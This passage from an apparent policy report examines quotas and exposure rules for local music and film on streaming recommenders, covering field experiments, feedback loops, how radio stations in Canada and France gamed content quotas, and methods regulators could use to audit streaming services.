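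ZDF, one of Germany's national public broadcasters, uses several proxies for public values because it believes nobody can measure them directly (*Translating the Public Service Media Remit into Metrics and Algorithms*, 2022). *Personalization@ZDF* (Grün, 2023) lists coverage (how much of the catalogue the system recommends), novelty (how often it recommends niche programmes), diversity, and serendipity (how often it goes beyond a viewer's known interests). ZDF publishes explanations of its algorithms and measures.

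ZDF uses bandits, algorithms that try out different items and gradually favour those that do well, to recommend programmes that its older systems would overlook. In an early test at the top of the page, the automated places showed 150 different programmes a day across all viewers, though any one viewer might still have seen a narrow selection. Grün warns that a system can't recommend a varied list if its catalogue isn't varied or lacks the metadata to show that it is.

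The best public test comes from ARD, Germany's other big public broadcaster, which compared recommenders on real viewers. Hauck, Huber and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Public Service Media Recommendation Trade-offs with a Light Carbon Footprint*, randomly divided 109,318 users into five groups for two weeks. Three groups got personalised recommendations, one got picks from a fixed editorial list, and one got random programmes:

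| Recommendations | Click-through rate | Average part of a video played | Share of catalogue recommended | Share from the most popular 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ItemKNN | 3.87% | 49.7% | 78.6% | 79.4% |
| ALS | 3.60% | 45.3% | 70.4% | 80.8% |
| Mult-dae | 3.60% | 44.7% | 74.4% | 84.2% |
| Editorial list | 1.20% | 32.7% | 3.6% | 98.0% |
| Random | 0.95% | 36.8% | 100% | 44.5% |

ItemKNN, the simplest of the three personalised methods, did best of them on every measure in the table, although its lead in clicks was too small to be reliable. It had slightly less variety within each list than the other two. In tests on past data, the neural network Mult-dae had looked best. A company that uses only past data to estimate what it would lose by following a rule could therefore be wrong even about which system to start from.

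The editorial list did badly, but the test put editors at a disadvantage because nobody updated the list for two weeks. Coverage and variety also weren't objectives for any of the models, and Hauck and colleagues only measured them afterwards. The result therefore shows that a broadcaster can get more engagement and more coverage by choosing its model well, but not what happens when a target makes a good model recommend something other than its top-ranked item.

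The random group's results give a rough upper estimate of the clicks a service would lose by reserving one place in ten for local programmes. If the service used ItemKNN for the other nine places and filled the tenth at random, the average click-through rate would fall from 3.87% to about 3.58%, a relative drop of 7.5%, assuming that clicks in one place don't affect the others. The service should lose less if it filled the tenth place with the local programme that best suited each viewer, provided its catalogue had enough local programmes to choose from.

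## What more exposure does for audiences and creators

A service that reserves places for local works loses some clicks, and a government accepts that loss for the sake of later effects on audiences and creators. If a music app in Montreal starts showing a listener more French songs, the listener may only play them, or may come to like them and look for more without prompting. The extra plays may go to new musicians, or to a few stars who already had plenty. No published field experiment appears to have promoted local works and then followed the audience, so the evidence comes from studies of playlists, podcasts, short videos and shopping apps.

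### Placement and plays

The effect of playlist placement is hard to measure because editors pick songs they expect to succeed. To get around this, Aguiar and Waldfogel (2018), in *Platforms, Promotion, and Product Discovery*, used 2017 Spotify data to compare each song's streams two days before it joined a big playlist with its streams one day after. They assumed that a song's underlying popularity doesn't jump in three days. Joining Today's Top Hits, which had 18.5 million followers, added about 260,000 streams a day, or 19.4 million over a typical stay. When songs left the list, their streams fell by slightly less than they had risen.

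New songs have no earlier streams to compare with, so Aguiar and Waldfogel used New Music Friday, a weekly list of 50 new songs that Spotify's editors rank separately for each country. The same song might be third in Canada and 20th in the United States. A song at number 1 was just under 50 percentage points more likely to reach a country's 200 most-streamed songs than the same song at number 50. The raw gap was over 80 points, but much of it came from editors ranking likely hits higher. The advantage shrank to 18 points at rank 10 and about 4 at rank 20. Songs stay on the list for only a week, but the effect of a high rank was still visible 100 days later.

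Local songs complicate the comparison because editors rank them higher at home, where audiences may like them more anyway. Aguiar and Waldfogel therefore repeated the analysis without domestic songs and got almost the same result. This makes the estimate more trustworthy, but the more careful version leaves out the songs a cultural rule would promote.

Playlists are only one route to a hit. *Platform Power Struggle* (Aguiar, Waldfogel and Zeijen, 2024) attributed 16% of top-200 songs' streams in early 2020 to the 3,267 most-followed new-music playlists, up from 12% in 2017.

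Who sees a work matters as well as how prominently it appears. In spring 2019, Spotify showed 852,937 subscribers who had never played a podcast on the service a row of ten podcasts, second from the top of the home screen. Half of them saw the podcasts most popular with people of the same age group, gender and country. The others saw podcasts that a neural network had picked based on their music listening. Holtz, Carterette and colleagues (2020), in *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, found that the personalised row produced 29% more podcast streams. Nearly all of the gain came from people who would otherwise not have tried a podcast. The experiment shows that a fixed number of slots for local works could produce quite different amounts of listening, depending on how well the service fills them. It doesn't show what more exposure does, because the row's size and position were the same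 for everyone.

### Whether taste changes

A play is weak evidence that a listener has developed a new taste. Aguiar and Waldfogel checked whether songs added to Spotify's Today's Top Hits playlist also sold better on iTunes, where Spotify's playlists have no direct effect. For the 82 songs they could match, sales ranks got worse. These songs were often already well known, so we can infer little about newcomers, but the test provides no evidence that playlist listeners became fans who bought the music.

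Holtz and colleagues found that the personalised row also affected what people played from other parts of the app, which is closer to a change in habits. Among people who played any podcasts, those with the personalised row listened less evenly across categories, scoring 11.5% lower on a standard diversity measure. Holtz and colleagues don't treat this as a causal effect, because the two rows drew in different people. Across users, listening became 6% more diverse, so people had less in common with one another. A service that matches local songs closely to each listener might similarly spread plays over more local artists while leaving Quebecers with fewer songs they all know.

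Holtz and colleagues also describe an observational study of Spotify by Anderson and colleagues, from the same year. The music users chose for themselves was more diverse than the music the algorithm chose for them, and users whose listening became more diverse did so by relying less on the algorithm. This could mean that recommendations narrow people's taste, or only that people who want variety prefer to look for it themselves.

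In 2022, one of China's largest short-video apps tried to reduce late-night use with clips of celebrities urging viewers to go to bed. It randomly chose 10% of its users for the campaign. Between 1 and 5 a.m., it added a small bonus to the clips' scores until one had appeared in the user's feed. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. Late-night use instead rose by 15% during the campaign, and total use by 2%. Eight weeks later, late-night use was still 3.6% higher.

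Luo and colleagues argue that the app had been showing some people too little celebrity content. Because it rarely showed them such clips, it collected few responses that could have changed its recommendations. The campaign produced new responses, and the recommender adjusted to them. In the following weeks, the app showed more of the kinds of video that usually appear alongside celebrity content, while live streams, which were not part of the experiment, gained no viewing time.

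If this is right, a few well-chosen French songs could reveal that a listener enjoys French rap, and the feed would keep offering it after the promotion ended. The promotion would have changed the system's estimate of the listener's taste without changing the taste itself. That would be enough for a government that believes there is unmet demand for local music.

One reason for caution is that a single clip among the roughly 400 videos a typical user gets each day seems a small cause for such a large effect. Celebrity entertainment also gained only 0.6% in feed share after the campaign, while games gained nearly 4%, which doesn't fit the explanation well. The theory predicts bigger changes for people who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content, but the differences between groups weren't statistically reliable. Feeds also have limited room, and music's share fell by about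 1% although nobody had set out to demote it.

### How exposure feeds on itself

Luo and colleagues' explanation relies on the feedback loop between what a service shows and what it learns, which normally disadvantages unfamiliar works. As responses to a song build up, the model can predict more precisely who will play it. If it predicts that many listeners are likely to play the song, the service shows it more often, and the predictions become more precise still. Predictions for a song that the service rarely shows stay imprecise, and the service seldom recommends it.

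*Correcting Exposure Bias for Link Recommendation* (2021) proves, under simplifying assumptions, that a system trained repeatedly on responses to its own recommendations will show items it has rarely shown less and less, even if they are relevant. In a simulated social network, however, Morini and colleagues found that the effect on visibility depended on the type of algorithm. Ranking by popularity concentrated visibility, while collaborative filtering, which recommends what similar users liked, spread it widely.

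For local music, Lesota, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *Oh, Behave!*, simulated the loop with the listening records of about 12,000 Last.fm users. In each round, an algorithm recommended ten songs to each user, the simulated user "played" one, and the algorithm trained again on the enlarged data. At the start, 18% of the average user's music was local. After 100 rounds, the local share had changed as follows, in percent of its original value:

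| Algorithm | Local share of recommendations | Local share of listening history |
|---|---|---|
| Most popular songs | −47.5% | −22.5% |
| NeuMF | −39.7% | −19.5% |
| MultiVAE | −21.2% | −10.5% |
| BPR | −6.6% | −7.0% |
| LightGCN | −3.5% (not reliable) | −3.6% (not reliable) |
| ItemKNN | +0.4% (not reliable) | +2.1% (not reliable) |

With NeuMF, local music fell from 18% to about 11% of recommendations. Both American music and music from other countries took its place. Lesota and colleagues suspect that local music's share fell because it was scarce to begin with.

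The simulated users always accepted one of the ten songs, with only a slight preference for the top of the list, and never searched for anything or put on an old favourite. Real listeners do both, which should weaken the loop. The simulation also had no skips, so it can't show what happens when a service shows people local songs they don't want.

### When promotion backfires

Streaming companies told Nordicity that quotas or "meddling with recommendation systems may backfire". The technical concern is that listeners will skip songs that are forced into their recommendations, and a model trained on those skips will then demote the songs the rule is meant to help.

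Suppose a service shows a French song 1,000 times to listeners it suits, and 5% of them play it. A new rule then leads the service to show the song 4,000 more times to people chosen with little care, and only 1% of them play it. The song now has 90 plays from 5,000 impressions, or 1.8%. A model that relied on this average would lower its prediction for everyone, including the listeners who liked the song. If the model took account of who the listeners were, it would still predict 5% for the first group and 1% for the second, so the extra exposure would not hurt the song among the listeners it suits.

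*Negative Feedback for Music Personalization* (Mei, Bembom and Ehmann, 2024) showed that a model at the radio company SiriusXM predicts the next song more accurately when it trains on real negative feedback and also takes skips into account. A service therefore has good reason to let its model learn from both, even though people often skip songs they like.

Evidence that forced promotion leads to demotion is much weaker. In *AliBoost*, Shen, Bei and colleagues (2025) describe "negative boosting" on Alibaba's shopping platforms, where a new item is promoted to poorly matched users and then fails to win further exposure by itself. But they illustrate this with a made-up example rather than measuring it. Failing to win further exposure is also milder than ending up worse off than before.

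The nearest direct test is from Taobao, another Alibaba service, whose video feed added randomly chosen videos from categories a user hadn't seen in the past 15 days. *From Waste to Discovery* (Fan, Meng and colleagues, 2026) reports that this didn't significantly increase the number of new categories people encountered or significantly reduce views. The test didn't measure whether the promoted videos fared worse later.

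Fan and colleagues got better results on Taobao, whose ranking model scores hundreds of videos for every request and shows only a few. They saved the unfamiliar videos that had scored well without being shown, and put them back among the candidates over the next 30 days. People encountered 3.5% more new categories and watched 2.6% more videos to the end. A music service could do the same with French songs that narrowly miss being recommended. But this would help only listeners for whom some French songs already score well, and the listeners a cultural policy is most meant to reach may have no such songs.

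Fan and colleagues also found that the model overestimated clicks on unfamiliar videos by 15%, compared with 4% for familiar ones. The error reached 24% when the service boosted the unfamiliar videos' scores. In the Chinese sleep campaign, by contrast, the recommender had apparently underestimated what people would enjoy. Both findings can be true because a service can check its predictions only for items it has shown. It shows the items with the highest predictions, which include those it overrated. The items it underrated are not shown, so they get no clicks that could reveal the error.

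The simplest way for engineers to limit the damage from skips is to discount forced impressions. If each of the 4,000 extra impressions in the example counted as a tenth of an impression, the song's average would be 3.9% instead of 1.8%. Ignoring them altogether would restore the 5%, but it would also discard the data from listeners who discovered that they liked the song.

A more principled method gives a play or skip more weight if the system was unlikely to show the item, and less if a rule made its appearance nearly certain. *Correcting Exposure Bias for Link Recommendation* shows that correcting for exposure keeps relevant but rarely shown items in circulation. *Modeling User Exposure in Recommendation* (2015) takes a related approach and estimates whether the user saw the item at all. If a French song sits in a row that nobody scrolls down to, the lack of plays is almost no evidence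 about the song.

Shen and colleagues' system promotes new items in stages. Each item starts with a small budget of impressions and gets a larger one only if its click-through rate beats the average for its category by a set margin; otherwise it drops out. After the system was introduced, the share of new items getting fewer than ten views a day one month after launch fell from 41% to 25%. Under a rule to promote local culture, the choice of category would matter a great deal. A new French rapper would have a fair chance when compared with other new French rap, but hardly any when compared with the average for all pop music.

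The objection is therefore a good argument against filling a quota at random but a weaker one against having a quota, because the company controls how well it matches the songs to listeners and what its model learns from skips.

### What radio quotas can predict

Canada, France and Australia have long required radio stations to play domestic music, and the economics of those quotas starts from a simple product:

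Local listening = total listening × local share of airtime

Suppose a station has 100,000 hours of listening a week and plays 20% local music, which gives 20,000 hours of local listening. If a new rule raises the share to 40% and total listening falls by 30%, local listening still rises to 28,000 hours. It falls only if the station loses more than half its total listening. Going from 40% to 44% is riskier, because a loss of just over 9% of total listening would cancel the gain. A quota can thus reduce local listening, and a small increase to an already high quota can do so even if few listeners leave.

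On a personalised service, a listener who dislikes a song can skip it and stay, so each unwelcome song should drive away fewer people than it would on radio. Some evidence suggests that listeners tolerate steering. In an experiment recounted by Aguiar and colleagues, the American internet radio service Pandora varied how much music it played from each major record company, and listeners showed no significant negative reaction. But a song's language is much easier to notice than its record company. The experiment is therefore better evidence that listeners would accept a mild preference for local songs than that they would accept a large share of songs in another language.

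Quotas should also affect how much local music people make. A radio station has to fill its local airtime, so a quota guarantees demand for local recordings, including mediocre ones. An exposure rule creates a weaker incentive, because streaming services pay for plays and a song that listeners scroll past earns nothing. Musicians would have less reason to make mediocre songs, and investors would be less sure of getting their money back.

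Either kind of rule could raise or lower the quality of local music. Protection from foreign competition lets weaker songs through, but a dependable home market also lets musicians improve. A recommender adds a useful pressure that radio lacks, because local songs compete for each listener's reserved places based on how likely that listener is to play them. A radio programmer has to choose songs that suit everyone at once, which favours a few safe local hits.

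### Which creators gain

Playlist placement can help new artists. Aguiar and Waldfogel found that, among artists who released their first recording in 2017, a high place on New Music Friday raised the chance of reaching the charts by about as much as it did for other artists, though this estimate was less precise because it was based on fewer songs.

The gains are uneven, however. First place on the American list added about 14 million streams and fifth place about 2.1 million, while songs below tenth place gained little. At the rates Spotify was reportedly paying, first place brought rights holders between $84,000 and $117,000. In a country with a tenth of the American streams, the same position would bring roughly a tenth as much, before the label took its share.

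A rise in the local total can therefore mean very little for most local musicians. Suppose a rule adds 2 million plays for 1,000 French-language artists, divided in proportion to their existing plays, and five stars already have 60% of those plays. The stars get 1.2 million of the new plays. The other 995 share 800,000, an average of about 800 each, which would earn them less than $7 each even at the higher rate.

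The kind of playlist affects who benefits. On Spotify's big global playlists in 2017, roughly three quarters or more of the songs were American. On the New Music Friday playlists, about a third were American and just under a fifth were domestic. About half the songs on those playlists came from independent labels. A rule that got local songs onto new-music playlists would do more for newcomers than one that got them onto playlists of established hits.

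Platforms can also change who gets promoted when it suits them, and independent music is widely thought to cost Spotify less. Aguiar and colleagues found that independent labels' share of promotion on Spotify's new-music playlists rose from 38% in late 2017 to 55% in early 2020. Spotify was also adding playlist places, which let it try out more songs and find more hits from both independent and major labels. A cultural rule could similarly reserve some places for trying out new local artists, instead of giving every place to the local songs predicted to do best.

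Even plays don't fully measure what an artist gains. *De-centering the (Traditional) User* (2025) distinguishes plays from an audience, meaning people who keep listening, come to concerts and buy merchandise. An audience takes a long time to show up in the data, so the paper looks at whether a recommender introduces an artist to new listeners. Unlike stars, emerging artists need these introductions. If a service meets its target by playing a Quebec singer more often to existing fans, the singer earns a little more but gains no new listeners.

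Canadian artists could also lose streams abroad if other countries favoured their own music. Aguiar and Waldfogel's data hint at how this could happen. Foreign songs ranked lower on New Music Friday in countries with large music markets, apparently because domestic songs pushed them down, and the lower ranks reduced their chances of reaching the charts. Canada has more to lose from this than most countries because, according to Music Canada, Canadian artists ranked third among the world's top 1,000 singles, behind only the Americans and the British.

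Exposure at home isn't always what makes an artist successful abroad. Many people credit the international success of Lorde, a singer from New Zealand, to a playlist run by Sean Parker, the American co-founder of Napster. Success abroad also doesn't necessarily bring money back to the artist's home country. Nordicity found that as Canadian artists grow, the biggest gains often go to foreign rights holders.

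## How a rule is met without serving its purpose, and how to detect it

A service can meet an exposure target without any listener finding a new singer. The company may have done this deliberately, or the target may have been a poor measure of discovery from the start. Both problems are examples of Goodhart's law, usually quoted as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The best evidence of how this happens comes from radio, because stations have had decades to find ways around music quotas.

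### Why measures stop working

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart said of monetary policy that a pattern in the data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes" (quoted in *Embedded Agency*, 2019). According to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), Keith Hoskin reworded the remark and Marilyn Strathern popularized it.

Goodhart's law covers several kinds of failure, and *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises four that the researchers Manheim and Garrabrant had distinguished. The mildest is a weak proxy, where the measure and the goal are only loosely correlated. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of a basketball team that picks players by height alone. Impressions of French songs are a weak proxy for discovery, because some of them go to people who already know the song.

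A measure can also work in the ordinary range but fail when someone pushes it to an extreme. If French songs rise from 5% to 15% of a listener's recommendations, the listener may find a few to like, but at 95% the listener may leave.

Sometimes the measure and the goal rise together although neither causes the other. A service that sets out to serve Danish viewers may, for that reason, have both many Danish films and many people watching them. A global service wouldn't gain the same audience by copying that catalogue.

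The fourth failure is deliberate gaming, in which a company that knows how the regulator will judge it looks for the easiest way to score well.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) uses a very simple model to show how much damage a flawed measure can do:

M = G + ξ

Suppose a service's score on a measure equals its result on the goal plus a discrepancy. If the goal and the discrepancy are independent, vary equally and both follow a bell curve, a service that scores ten points above average on the measure will typically be five points above average on the goal. The measure overstates the result, but a higher score still predicts a better one. If the discrepancy takes enormous values more often than the goal does (it has a power-law tail thicker than the goal's), the measure and the goal are negatively correlated among the highest scores.

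Gaming could easily produce such discrepancies. Suppose most services count French songs honestly, but one counts a French playlist that it plays all night to idle devices. Its score could be far above the others and mean almost nothing. A regulator could find that the measure works well on ordinary services and still be wrong about the service with the highest score.

### Playing the songs when few people listen

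Canadian stations used to bunch their Canadian songs outside peak listening times, in blocks that people mocked as "beaver hours", according to the encyclopedia entry *Canadian content*. The CRTC responded by applying the quota separately to the busiest hours. Under the Government of Canada's *Radio Regulations, 1986*, at least 35% of a commercial station's popular songs must be Canadian, both over the whole week and between 6 a.m. and 6 p.m. from Monday to Friday. On French-language commercial stations, 65% of popular vocal songs must also be in French over the week, and 55% during those daytime hours.

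The lower daytime figure still lets a station shift some French songs to evenings and weekends. The broadcast week has 126 hours, 60 of them in the weekday daytime. A station that plays songs at a steady rate could play 55% French songs in those 60 hours and make up the difference with 74% in the evenings and at weekends.

Private broadcasters asked the CRTC to extend the daytime period to run from 5 a.m. to 7 p.m. In its review of commercial radio, the CRTC (2022) refused because listening roughly doubles from the 5 a.m. hour to the 6 a.m. hour and declines in the late afternoon. The longer period would have covered more hours, but it would also have let a station play Canadian songs at 5 a.m. instead of at 8 a.m.

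Some French radio stations played sixty French-language titles in one go early in the morning to meet their quota, according to *Mission «flash» sur les quotas de chansons francophones applicables aux radios privées*, a report to the French National Assembly (Provendier and Victory, 2019). The regulator now counts a title only if it plays for at least two minutes or, if shorter, in full. The quota also applies only to hours when many people listen, which since 2021 have started at 6 a.m. on weekdays and ended at 10:30 p.m.

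Applying a quota only within set hours is a crude fix, because audiences vary a lot within those hours. *La radio en 2024* (2025), from France's national music centre (CNM), uses a better measure called "musical contacts", which weights each play by the number of people listening to that station in that quarter of an hour. A song that reaches 1,000 people before dawn counts a tenth as much as one that reaches 10,000 at breakfast, so a station would gain nothing by moving songs to quiet hours if its quota were measured this way. The CNM uses the measure for research, and the legal quotas are still shares of what stations play.

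### Counting several songs as one

Quebec's radio stations found a loophole in how Canada's regulations count songs. The regulations treat a montage, edited together from excerpts of several recordings, as one musical selection. A French-language station could therefore play a long run of excerpts from English hits and count it as a single English song.

In December 2010 ADISQ, which represents Quebec's music industry, complained that stations were doing this with songs they played almost in full. The CRTC checked one week of that year at CKOI-FM in Montreal and found 101 montages, which the station had counted entirely as English selections. They averaged more than 13 minutes each and filled about 22 and a half hours, or 17.9% of the week's programming (CRTC, 2011). At CKTF-FM in Gatineau, the CRTC found 75 montages filling 14.5% of a week.

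Counting a montage as one selection can greatly overstate the share of French songs a station plays. Say a station plays 65 French selections and 35 English ones, and ten of the English ones are montages of five songs each. The official French share is 65%, but listeners hear 65 French songs and 75 English ones, so only 46% of the songs are French.

Cogeco, responding for CKOI-FM, argued that the rules set no maximum length for a montage and that the CRTC should change its policy if it wanted a stricter one. This is a reasonable complaint about fair notice, but the CRTC had warned stations in 2006 not to use montages to get around the French quota. Its 1998 notice also required a montage's excerpts to be "tightly woven" around something like a common rhythm or theme, and a later bulletin repeated that unrelated songs played back to back don't qualify.

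The stations offered to limit montages to 14% of the week. The CRTC set the limit at 10%, or 12 hours and 36 minutes, and gave CKTF-FM a short licence renewal, partly because of its use of montages and partly because it had directed a payment to an ineligible school. In *New CRTC Requirements on Music Montages for the French Language Radio Industry* (2011), Cogeco Diffusion promised that CKOI-FM would comply and noted that it did not yet own the station during the period examined.

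The cap narrowed the loophole but did not close it. A witness before a parliamentary committee estimated that stations actually broadcast ten percentage points less French music than the 65% quota requires (openparliament.ca). In 2022 the CRTC concluded that montages could reduce the presence of French songs even at stations that stayed within the cap, and said it would propose removing montages from the definition of a selection.

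The CRTC anticipated that stations could respond by stringing together English excerpts of 59 seconds, none of which would count because a selection has to last at least one uninterrupted minute. It therefore also planned to drop the minimum length for excerpts. As of July 2026, however, the regulations still counted a montage as one selection.

Broadcasters defended montages as a way to keep their audience by balancing French and English music. The CRTC said this appeared to be an admission that they used montages to bypass the quota. They were probably doing both, because they believed listeners wanted more English hits. CAB, the private broadcasters' association, has since asked openly for a French quota of 40%, which it considers closer to what people choose to play. The CRTC had replied to similar arguments in 2022 that quotas aren't meant to mirror listening habits, and that a survey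 had found strong support for the quota among French speakers. The dispute about the right number is legitimate, but montages let broadcasters lower the quota in effect without persuading the CRTC to change it.

### Filling a quota with ten songs

French radio stations could comply with their quota and still do little for most musicians. A 1994 law required stations to play 40% French-language songs, when some played as little as 5%. By 2014, a report for the culture ministry had found that most commercial stations filled the bulk of their quota with about ten songs. Provendier and Victory note that at some stations, ten songs accounted for 75% of the quota.

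In 2016 lawmakers limited how much heavily repeated songs could count toward the quota. A station may still play a French hit as often as it likes, but plays beyond a threshold don't count. For example, a station might need 400 French-language plays, of which its ten most-played titles can supply at most 200. If it plays those ten titles 300 times, 100 of those plays don't count, and it must make them up with other French songs.

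The regulator later studied four major stations and found that they were playing 23% to 46% more French-language titles than before and had almost stopped putting French songs in very heavy rotation. The cap didn't apply to foreign songs, though, so stations kept repeating foreign hits while playing each French hit less. Across French radio, the number of French-language titles among the 100 most played rose from 33 in 2015 to 46 in early 2019, while the number of French-language artists in the top ten fell from three to two. A change of one artist is weak evidence, but the cap could plausibly have caused it. Some independent producers opposed the cap because they had no foreign hits to make up for the lost plays.

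People gamed the definitions too. A song counts as French if more than half of its sung text is in French or a regional language, so a few extra words can decide whether it qualifies, and Provendier and Victory had gathered that some very famous artists knew this. Stations also had to play "new talent", which then meant artists without two gold records. Two established stars could count as new talent again by forming a duo, and the two deputies suggested that this might explain some unexpected duets. Since 2021 artists have needed higher sales to count as established, but the definition, as the CNM quotes it, doesn't expressly exclude such duos.

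Another definition worked against its purpose even though no one gamed it. A song counted as a "new production" only after a station had played it three times a week for two consecutive weeks. Stations that tried out many new songs with only a few plays each, as the law encouraged, got no credit for some of them.

The rules are still in dispute. In July, *Voltage* (Satellifacts, 2026) reported that Arcom, France's broadcasting regulator, had formally ordered a station specialising in young talent to meet its French-song obligations. A few days later, Arcom and the CNM declined to propose changes to the quotas and left the matter to talks between radio stations and the music industry (Burnod, *Arcom / CNM*, 2026).

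### What streaming services might do

Canadian streaming services are not yet subject to discoverability conditions, so predictions about how they might game them rest mostly on arithmetic and on what radio stations did. Europe already requires at least 30% of the works in a catalogue to be European, and the cheapest way to comply may not involve any new European works.

A service with 1,200 titles, 300 of them European, has a European share of 25%. It can raise that share to 30% by deleting 200 of the other titles. Viewers gain nothing from this, and they won't notice the loss if nobody watched the deleted titles. To reach 30% by adding works instead, the service would need 86 more European titles. Because each season of a series counts as a title, nine old European series with ten seasons each would be enough.

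The share of European titles is about the same in all these cases, but their number is 300 in the first and roughly 390 in the others. A regulator can therefore detect the trimming by asking for the number as well as the share. To detect the padding, it also needs to know how old the added titles are and whether anyone watches them.

Radio quotas set as a percentage of songs have a similar weakness, because a station can meet them while playing fewer French songs if it plays less music and talks more. Leclerc, a Quebec radio company, proposed a quota based on the number of French songs instead. The CRTC rejected this partly because a station that plays a lot of music could then let its French share fall. Requiring both a minimum number and a minimum share would address both weaknesses.

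European law counts British works as European, which lifts the average share of European films on offer above the 30% threshold. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory's catalogue figures for June 2024, that share was 32% with British films and 24% without them. Whether this defeats the rule's purpose depends on whether the rule was meant to limit Hollywood's dominance or to help films from smaller countries.

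| Tactic | Documented or predicted | Sign that reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting foreign titles | Predicted | The eligible share rises but the number of eligible titles doesn't |
| Padding the catalogue with cheap titles | Predicted | Many added titles are old and get almost no viewing; some leave soon after the reporting date |
| Meeting a European quota with British works | Documented and legal | Separate figures for national, other EU and British works |
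| Putting local works in rows few users reach | Predicted | The share of items loaded is much higher than the share that appeared on screens |
| Aiming impressions at existing fans | Predicted | The average rises but the proportion of users above a minimum doesn't |
| Reporting with self-designed metrics | Predicted; companies already use their own labels | An outsider can't reproduce the figure from raw logs, or it jumps when a definition changes |
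| Dressing up uploads to qualify | Predicted; French radio has a documented relative | Works cluster just above the threshold, or their metadata changes after the rule takes effect |

The evidence that services pad their catalogues to meet quotas is suggestive at best. Films from other EU countries make up a smaller share of viewing than of catalogues, which could mean that services stock them to fill the quota. It could equally mean that viewers are less interested in films from other countries. Services might also stock just as many of these films without a quota.

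Two of the tactics can arise without bad intent, so a regulator who looks only for cheating will miss them. Engineers may build a separate Canadian row, the kind of silo the CRTC warned against, simply because it is easy. A target based on an average favours existing fans even when nobody intends it to, as it did with listeners A and B.

Companies can also meet a requirement to have a plan while doing little to carry it out. Nordicity found that "box-ticking" discoverability plans helped weaken marketing campaigns for Canadian works. The same could happen with the commitments that streaming services will propose to the CRTC, because a plan is easy to file and to check.

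If a service gives French songs extra exposure, uploaders have their own reason to game the rule. They could upload an instrumental with a French title and a few spoken French words, or generate thousands of French songs with AI. The French radio rule sets its threshold at half the sung text. If an unusual number of songs had 51% to 55% of their words in French, and few had 45% to 49%, this would indicate that the threshold was influencing how songs are written.

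### Fake listeners

People can also fake plays to meet a target based on them. *CoSimRec* (Li, Shao and Lyu, 2026) simulated coordinated accounts that all engaged with chosen items. It counted success only in the recommendations that ordinary users received, and compared each run with an identical run in which the coordinated accounts did nothing.

When items were ranked by popularity using Last.fm music data, the coordinated accounts raised the chosen items' share of ordinary users' recommendations by 47 percentage points. The rise was 14 points with film data and about zero when recommendations were random. LightGCN, a more complex algorithm that learns from the network of users and items, was harder to manipulate. In a separate test with film ratings, fake profiles had essentially no effect until their injection ratio reached 20%, and at 25% the rise was about 3.5 points.

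The main tests simulated only 200 users and 1,000 items, so their results can't predict what would happen on Spotify. The method is more useful, because an auditor could also leave suspected fake accounts out of the count and compare local works' exposure with a matched baseline. The service would then get no credit for showing local works to bots.

Coordinated listening can be legitimate. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* proposes that listeners who can't change a streaming service's algorithm coordinate to steer its recommendations towards emerging artists. Fans of Quebec music could do the same. A service that treated every organised campaign as fraud might suppress some of the enthusiasm that cultural policy is meant to create.

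### Five ways to check

The CRTC detected the montages by comparing a station's music list with recordings of what it had broadcast. The Government of Canada requires stations to keep a log and an audio recording for at least four weeks. In France, the monitoring company Yacast tracks 65 stations around the clock for the CNM. Its staff listen to each title to identify its language, and when a station plays a mix, they mark where each song begins, so a montage would count as several songs. About 1,000 French stations have broadcasting obligations, but these 65 account for 77% of radio listening (excluding the news station France Info).

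Nobody can record a personalised service like this, because it has no single broadcast. Auditors have to combine several partial views.

**Reports from the platform** cover every user and cost the regulator little. But the company chooses what to count, so the reports are best for tracking one service over time, as long as its definitions stay the same.

**Data demands** let a regulator do the counting itself. The CRTC can require audience information that doesn't identify individuals. To check a minimum for each user, it would need to know which impressions went to the same person. The company could show this by replacing each name with a random code. But a long listening history can identify someone even without a name, so the company may have to do the per-user calculation itself. A regulator also can't demand data the company never logged, such as whether a row appeared on the screen.

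**Test accounts** don't require the company's cooperation. An auditor can create two accounts that differ only in whether they have played French music, and record what the service shows each of them. This is the best way to find out how the system reacts to a particular habit. It can't show what the public sees, because the accounts belong to invented people with short histories. A company might also recognise the accounts and give them more compliant recommendations, as Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to run more cleanly during emissions tests.

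**Donated data** comes from real people who install software that records their screens or who download and share their own history. These volunteers aren't typical users. People who care about Quebec music are more likely to take part in a study of it, and the service probably shows them more of it. Downloaded histories often list what someone played but not what the service displayed. Software that runs in a web browser can't record what appears on a television or in a phone app.

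**Researcher access** adds expertise that regulators may lack. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request internal data from very large platforms to study systemic risks. They can ask questions that nobody thought to put in a report. But approval is slow, and Article 40 doesn't cover services like Netflix or cultural questions with no link to a systemic risk.

Auditors can learn more by using these methods on the same sessions. If a volunteer's software recorded three French songs on the screen and the company's log for that session lists nine, the log or the company's counting method is wrong. This check is the closest equivalent to comparing the tapes with the music list. It works even if the volunteers aren't typical, because it tests the company's records rather than estimating a national average.

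### How many impressions to sample

To estimate an average, an auditor needs a random sample that is large enough. Suppose the true exposure share is about 20%, and the auditor wants to be within one percentage point of it with 95% confidence. If impressions were independent of one another, the number required would be:

n = 1.96² × 0.20 × 0.80 ÷ 0.01² ≈ 6,150

They aren't independent, because they come in sessions. Someone who opens a French playlist sees one French song after another, so the second song adds little new information. The standard correction multiplies the sample by the design effect, where m is the number of impressions in a session and ρ is how strongly they resemble each other:

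Design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With 40 impressions in a session and a correlation of 0.2 between them, the design effect is 1 + 39 × 0.2 = 8.8. The auditor therefore needs about 54,000 impressions, or 1,350 sessions. An auditor who ignored the correlation would stop after about 154 sessions and have a margin of error of roughly three points instead of one. With that margin, the auditor could mistake a service at 18% for one that meets a 20% target.

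Longer sessions add little information. Forty impressions from one session are worth about 4.5 independent ones, and 400 would be worth just under five. Recording more sessions is much better, preferably from different people, since one person's sessions also resemble each other.

These figures are for a single average. A separate estimate for teenagers, with the same precision, requires another 1,350 sessions from teenagers. If the auditor can accept a margin of two points, about 340 sessions are enough for each group. A larger sample does not correct for unrepresentative volunteers. If they see 25% French songs while the public sees 20%, adding more volunteers like them only makes the estimate of 25% more precise.

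### Making a rule harder to game

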